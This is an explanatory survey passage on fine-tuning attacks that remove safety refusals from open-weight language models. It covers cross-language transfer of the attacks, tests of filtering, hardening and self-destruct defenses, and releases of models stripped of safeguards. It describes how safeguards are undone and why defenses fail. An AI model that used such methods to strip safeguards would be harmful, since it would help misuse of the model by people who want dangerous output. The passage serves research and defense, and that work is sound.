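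These explanations are compatible, and none has been shown to apply to every model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and that it does not show that training after pretraining affects only style.

The results in Chinese and French are harder to explain by a change in the opening words of responses. "I cannot" and its Chinese equivalent are different tokens, so making one less likely need not affect the other. The change must spread between languages through something they share inside the model.

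### Transfer across languages

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, each on 100 harmful examples in a single language. They then tested each model in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog. They counted an answer as a violation only if two automatic judges both classified it as harmful.

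Training in one language weakened refusals in all the others. The table shows some results for Qwen-2 after training in English, along with its scores on a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Test language | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 61.7 | 63.2 |
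| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 50.5 | 42.0 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 54.2 | 51.1 |

The violation rates are well below those in *Shadow Alignment*, but the judging was stricter and the questions were different. The important result is that the rates are similar across languages. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with rates rising from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian and from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic. The paper describes the models' general abilities as preserved, which is accurate for most languages but not for Bengali in Qwen-2, where the score fell by 8.5 points.

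They call themselves the first to identify this transfer between languages, although Yang and colleagues had reported it for Chinese and French a year earlier, on a smaller scale and without investigating the cause.

Poppi and colleagues attribute the transfer to weights that affect safety in several languages at once. They scored each weight by how much it changed during fine-tuning, multiplied by how strongly it affected the model's tendency to give harmful answers in a particular language, and kept the top 20% for each language. In Qwen-2 trained on English, the English and Chinese sets overlapped by 71.4% and the English and Arabic sets by 61.5%. Random sets would overlap by 20%, and a set chosen with harmless English examples overlapped by 36.2%.

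In this comparison, about 46% of the selected weights, or roughly 9% of the model, were common to all five languages. Copying only those weights from the fine-tuned model into the original raised the original's violation rates to between 20% and 32%. Copying them into a version of Llama 3.1 that other developers had adapted to Turkish raised its violation rate in Turkish from 2.9% to 19.4%, even though Turkish was not one of the five languages.

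Even when these weights were frozen, harmful fine-tuning undid refusals to a similar extent by changing other weights instead.

Shadow Alignment suggested that the models' shared multilingual ability carries the change between languages. The findings support this and point more specifically to shared weights that affect safety, but they come from newer models, so they don't establish what happened inside Llama 2 or Baichuan 2. Qwen-2, another Chinese model, had a lower violation rate in Chinese than in English even after training on Chinese examples. This suggests another explanation for Baichuan 2's remaining refusals in Chinese, which is that some refusals may be harder to remove in Chinese whatever the language of the training data. However, Poppi and colleagues note that the automatic judges may also be more sensitive in some languages than in others.

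Research on models' internal activity also points to a shared mechanism. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on a single direction, a pattern in that activity whose removal stops a model from refusing. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that removing the direction found with English prompts also made models comply with harmful requests in every other safety-aligned language tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions from languages with at least partial safety alignment transferred broadly, but those from languages in which the model had very weak refusals did not reliably affect refusals in any language.

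## 2024 to 2026: what became of the three protections the authors proposed

Yang and colleagues favored releasing models openly and wanted developers to make them harder to misuse. They ended their paper with three suggestions, which they did not test. Developers could filter harmful text out of the training data. They could develop stronger safeguards, for instance through adversarial training, in which a model trains against simulated attacks before release. They could also build self-destructing models, which lose their general abilities if someone fine-tunes them to be harmful.

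All three protections aim at tamper resistance, a measure of how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights or internal activations. Researchers had tried each of them by late 2026. Filtering had the best results, but it addresses a different problem from the one the 2023 paper exposed.

### Filtering the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes selected material from the text a model first learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications.

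The filter first kept every document that contained fewer than two keywords from a list, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. The strict version discarded the rest, including many harmless documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

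The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models scored low on it and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

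In 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that building safety into pretraining without making a model less helpful would be "about 10 times more astonishing" than more proof that fine-tuning can remove it. *Deep Ignorance* came close to doing this for one field of knowledge, in fairly small models.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt contained it, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking, a further defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of the defenses withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

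### Knowledge and refusals

The filtered models had no chat training, so the experiment mainly tested what a model knows, whereas the 2023 attack removed refusals. Casper and colleagues explain why success at filtering out knowledge does not carry over to protecting refusals. In the studies they review, filtering produced durable safeguards when it removed a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targeted simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

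A likely reason is that 100 examples can teach a chat model to comply, but teaching it a field of science takes far more text. After the 2023 attack, a filtered model would probably still comply with almost every request, but its answers on the filtered subjects would be less informative. That would matter for technical questions, such as those about malware, but much less for hate speech, which takes no special knowledge to write.

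Results also depend on how developers filter the data. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They find it hard to say why some attempts work and others don't, because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places this open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the announcement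 to growing fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking.

Even after filtering, the new model was far better at hacking than the old one, and its skill at ordinary programming probably explains much of the gain. Casper and colleagues had listed as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Moonshot's two scores are also for the model before any tampering, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning could restore the lost skill.

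### Why missing information is no guarantee

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that the absence of certain information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will take a long time to learn it.

One of their examples has just two weights, a and b. The model turns an input x, which is either +1 or −1, into the output abx. An attacker wants the output to equal x, so the loss to reduce is:

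L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Two versions of the model can have equally uninformative outputs but differ greatly in how well they resist training. If a developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, it outputs zero whatever the input, but one training step of size 1 raises a to 1 and solves the task. If a and b are both 0, the model also always outputs zero, but the slope of the loss is zero for both weights, so ordinary training never changes them.

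Many different sets of weights can also give a large model the same outputs but make it respond differently to training. Rosati and colleagues used this to retest two models from *Deep Ignorance*. They converted the filtered model's weights to an equivalent form, then briefly trained each version on WMDP-Bio questions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Questions kept out of training |
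|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can make this change, but the evidence is limited. The attack lasted 293 steps, against up to 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtered model still trailed by six points on the questions kept out of training, which are the better test of recovered knowledge. With only three runs, that gap could be due to chance. The evidence better supports their more careful conclusion that filtering can still be useful, but that a guarantee would also require limiting how fast a model can learn.

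### Hardening and self-destruction

The other two suggestions leave the knowledge in place and try to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sort fifteen such defenses into two strategies in *A Few Steps Further*. Hardening, which they call anchoring, tries to stop a model from learning harmful behavior. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but degrades the model's general abilities in the process.

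Adversarial training is a form of hardening. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack and penalizes the model if the attack makes progress:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. L_align is the usual penalty for unsafe or unhelpful answers, R measures the attack's progress, and λ sets how much that progress counts. Reducing the total should produce weights against which the simulated attack makes little progress.

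A self-destructing model can use a penalty that ties harmful learning to a loss of ability:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

One method, SEAM, works through gradients, which give the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker's step of size η moves the weights against g_h, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about:

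−η(g_c · g_h)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for everything else point in opposing directions. Each small step toward harmful answers then raises the loss on everything else, which makes the model worse at it.

Both strategies are weak because the developer has to guess what an attack will look like, and nothing enforces the protection after release. Gradients that oppose each other in the released model may stop doing so once an attacker has moved the weights far enough. Even if the developer trains the defense for longer, the attacker acts second and can always respond with more training.

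Zloczower and colleagues tested this by applying six defenses to four open-weight models and continuing the same harmful fine-tuning well beyond a short attack. They ran each combination with three settings, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, which rates how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. They measured ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

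In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase in harmfulness was 0.372, with a range from a negligible 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1-8B under the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so the defenses made almost no difference.

The next table shows the different outcomes of four runs under that setting. Vaccine and VAA are hardening methods, and CTRAP is a self-destruction method.

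| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The last row is the exception. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, under all three settings. But it left the model's ability score well below the 0.664 that the undefended Zephyr had started with. A longer attack might also have broken the defense.

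Some attackers would have ended up with a damaged model. In these runs, Qwen3 with VAA lost almost half its ability score, although VAA was designed to harden the model rather than damage it. CTRAP was designed to destroy the model, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only about an eighth of its score while becoming very harmful.

The study ran each combination once per setting, used one set of harmful examples and left nine of the fifteen defenses untested. It provides strong evidence that resistance to a short attack poorly predicts resistance to a long one, but weaker evidence about how the individual defenses compare.

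### A broader test

Developers of defenses often report that a model withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers ran the attacks, the best result was only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test meant to settle such disagreements.

They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, some of which imitated accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that produced the most harmful model while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, by at most 10%. The limit matters because without it, some attacked models gave very compliant answers but had lost nearly all their ability.

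Every model, including five versions of Llama 3-8B with published defenses, reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. One of these defenses, TAR, uses adversarial training of the kind described above. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack the model trained with it answered only about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

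The defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. When the researchers tuned a defense called Booster for that attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 after the attack instead of 0.56. Such methods might help when someone weakens a model by accident or when a company controls the fine-tuning, but they offered little protection against a determined person who has the weights, as in *Shadow Alignment*.

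### What developers do before release

If safeguards will probably fail, a developer can instead assess how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models.

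The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the best of the other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original gpt-oss.

*Shadow Alignment* mainly counted the questions that altered models answered, while OpenAI tried to measure how much help its altered model could give. OpenAI's conclusion depends on how hard its researchers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and on what other models could do in August 2025.

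Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers may miss serious risks or add superficial safeguards that look good in standard evaluations.

Meanwhile, altered models have become easy to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by Transformer on 11 November. The count relies on uploaders' own labels and includes models altered by methods other than fine-tuning. It does not show how many people use the models, or for what. The models available by November included a supposedly unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Even if such a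 model no longer refused requests, Moonshot's filtering would still limit what it had learned.

Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break that rule, and the site has enforced it unevenly. In early October it took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety alignment, told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the alignment themselves, but thought distributing the resulting models to everyone was different.

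### The dispute over open release

In Interconnects in October 2023, Lambert had predicted that people would share ready-made additions that undo a model's safety training. He still wanted companies to release their weights. He argued that safety training in weights anyone can change protects the developer from liability but does not stop malicious use. In his view, Meta needed safety training for its own products and its business partners, but responsibility for an altered model should pass to whoever altered and deployed it. He no longer cared much whether open models came with safety filters, because "the stuff that matters happens downstream."

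Yang and colleagues agreed with him about release but disagreed about the weights. They saw their result as a reason to build stronger protection into open models, and defended publishing the attack because malicious people could otherwise use it unnoticed.

Both positions are based on the benefits of openness. Yang and colleagues note that open models spare others the cost of building their own and can be adapted for law, health care and education. Casper and colleagues add that openness spreads power and lets outsiders study advanced models. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could examine the safety of a system close to the frontier. The tests by Zloczower, Hossain and their colleagues also depended on open weights.

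Later evidence mostly supports Lambert's view on refusals, since no defense has reliably preserved them against someone willing to keep training. It also gives Yang and colleagues some support on knowledge, because filtering can at least make certain subjects slower to recover. The potential harm has grown since 2023. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

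The two sides differ most on whether a protection that only delays an attacker is worth building. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it burdensome. They are unsure whether even that is achievable, because thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nobody yet knows whether having to find suitable training data would delay an attacker much longer.
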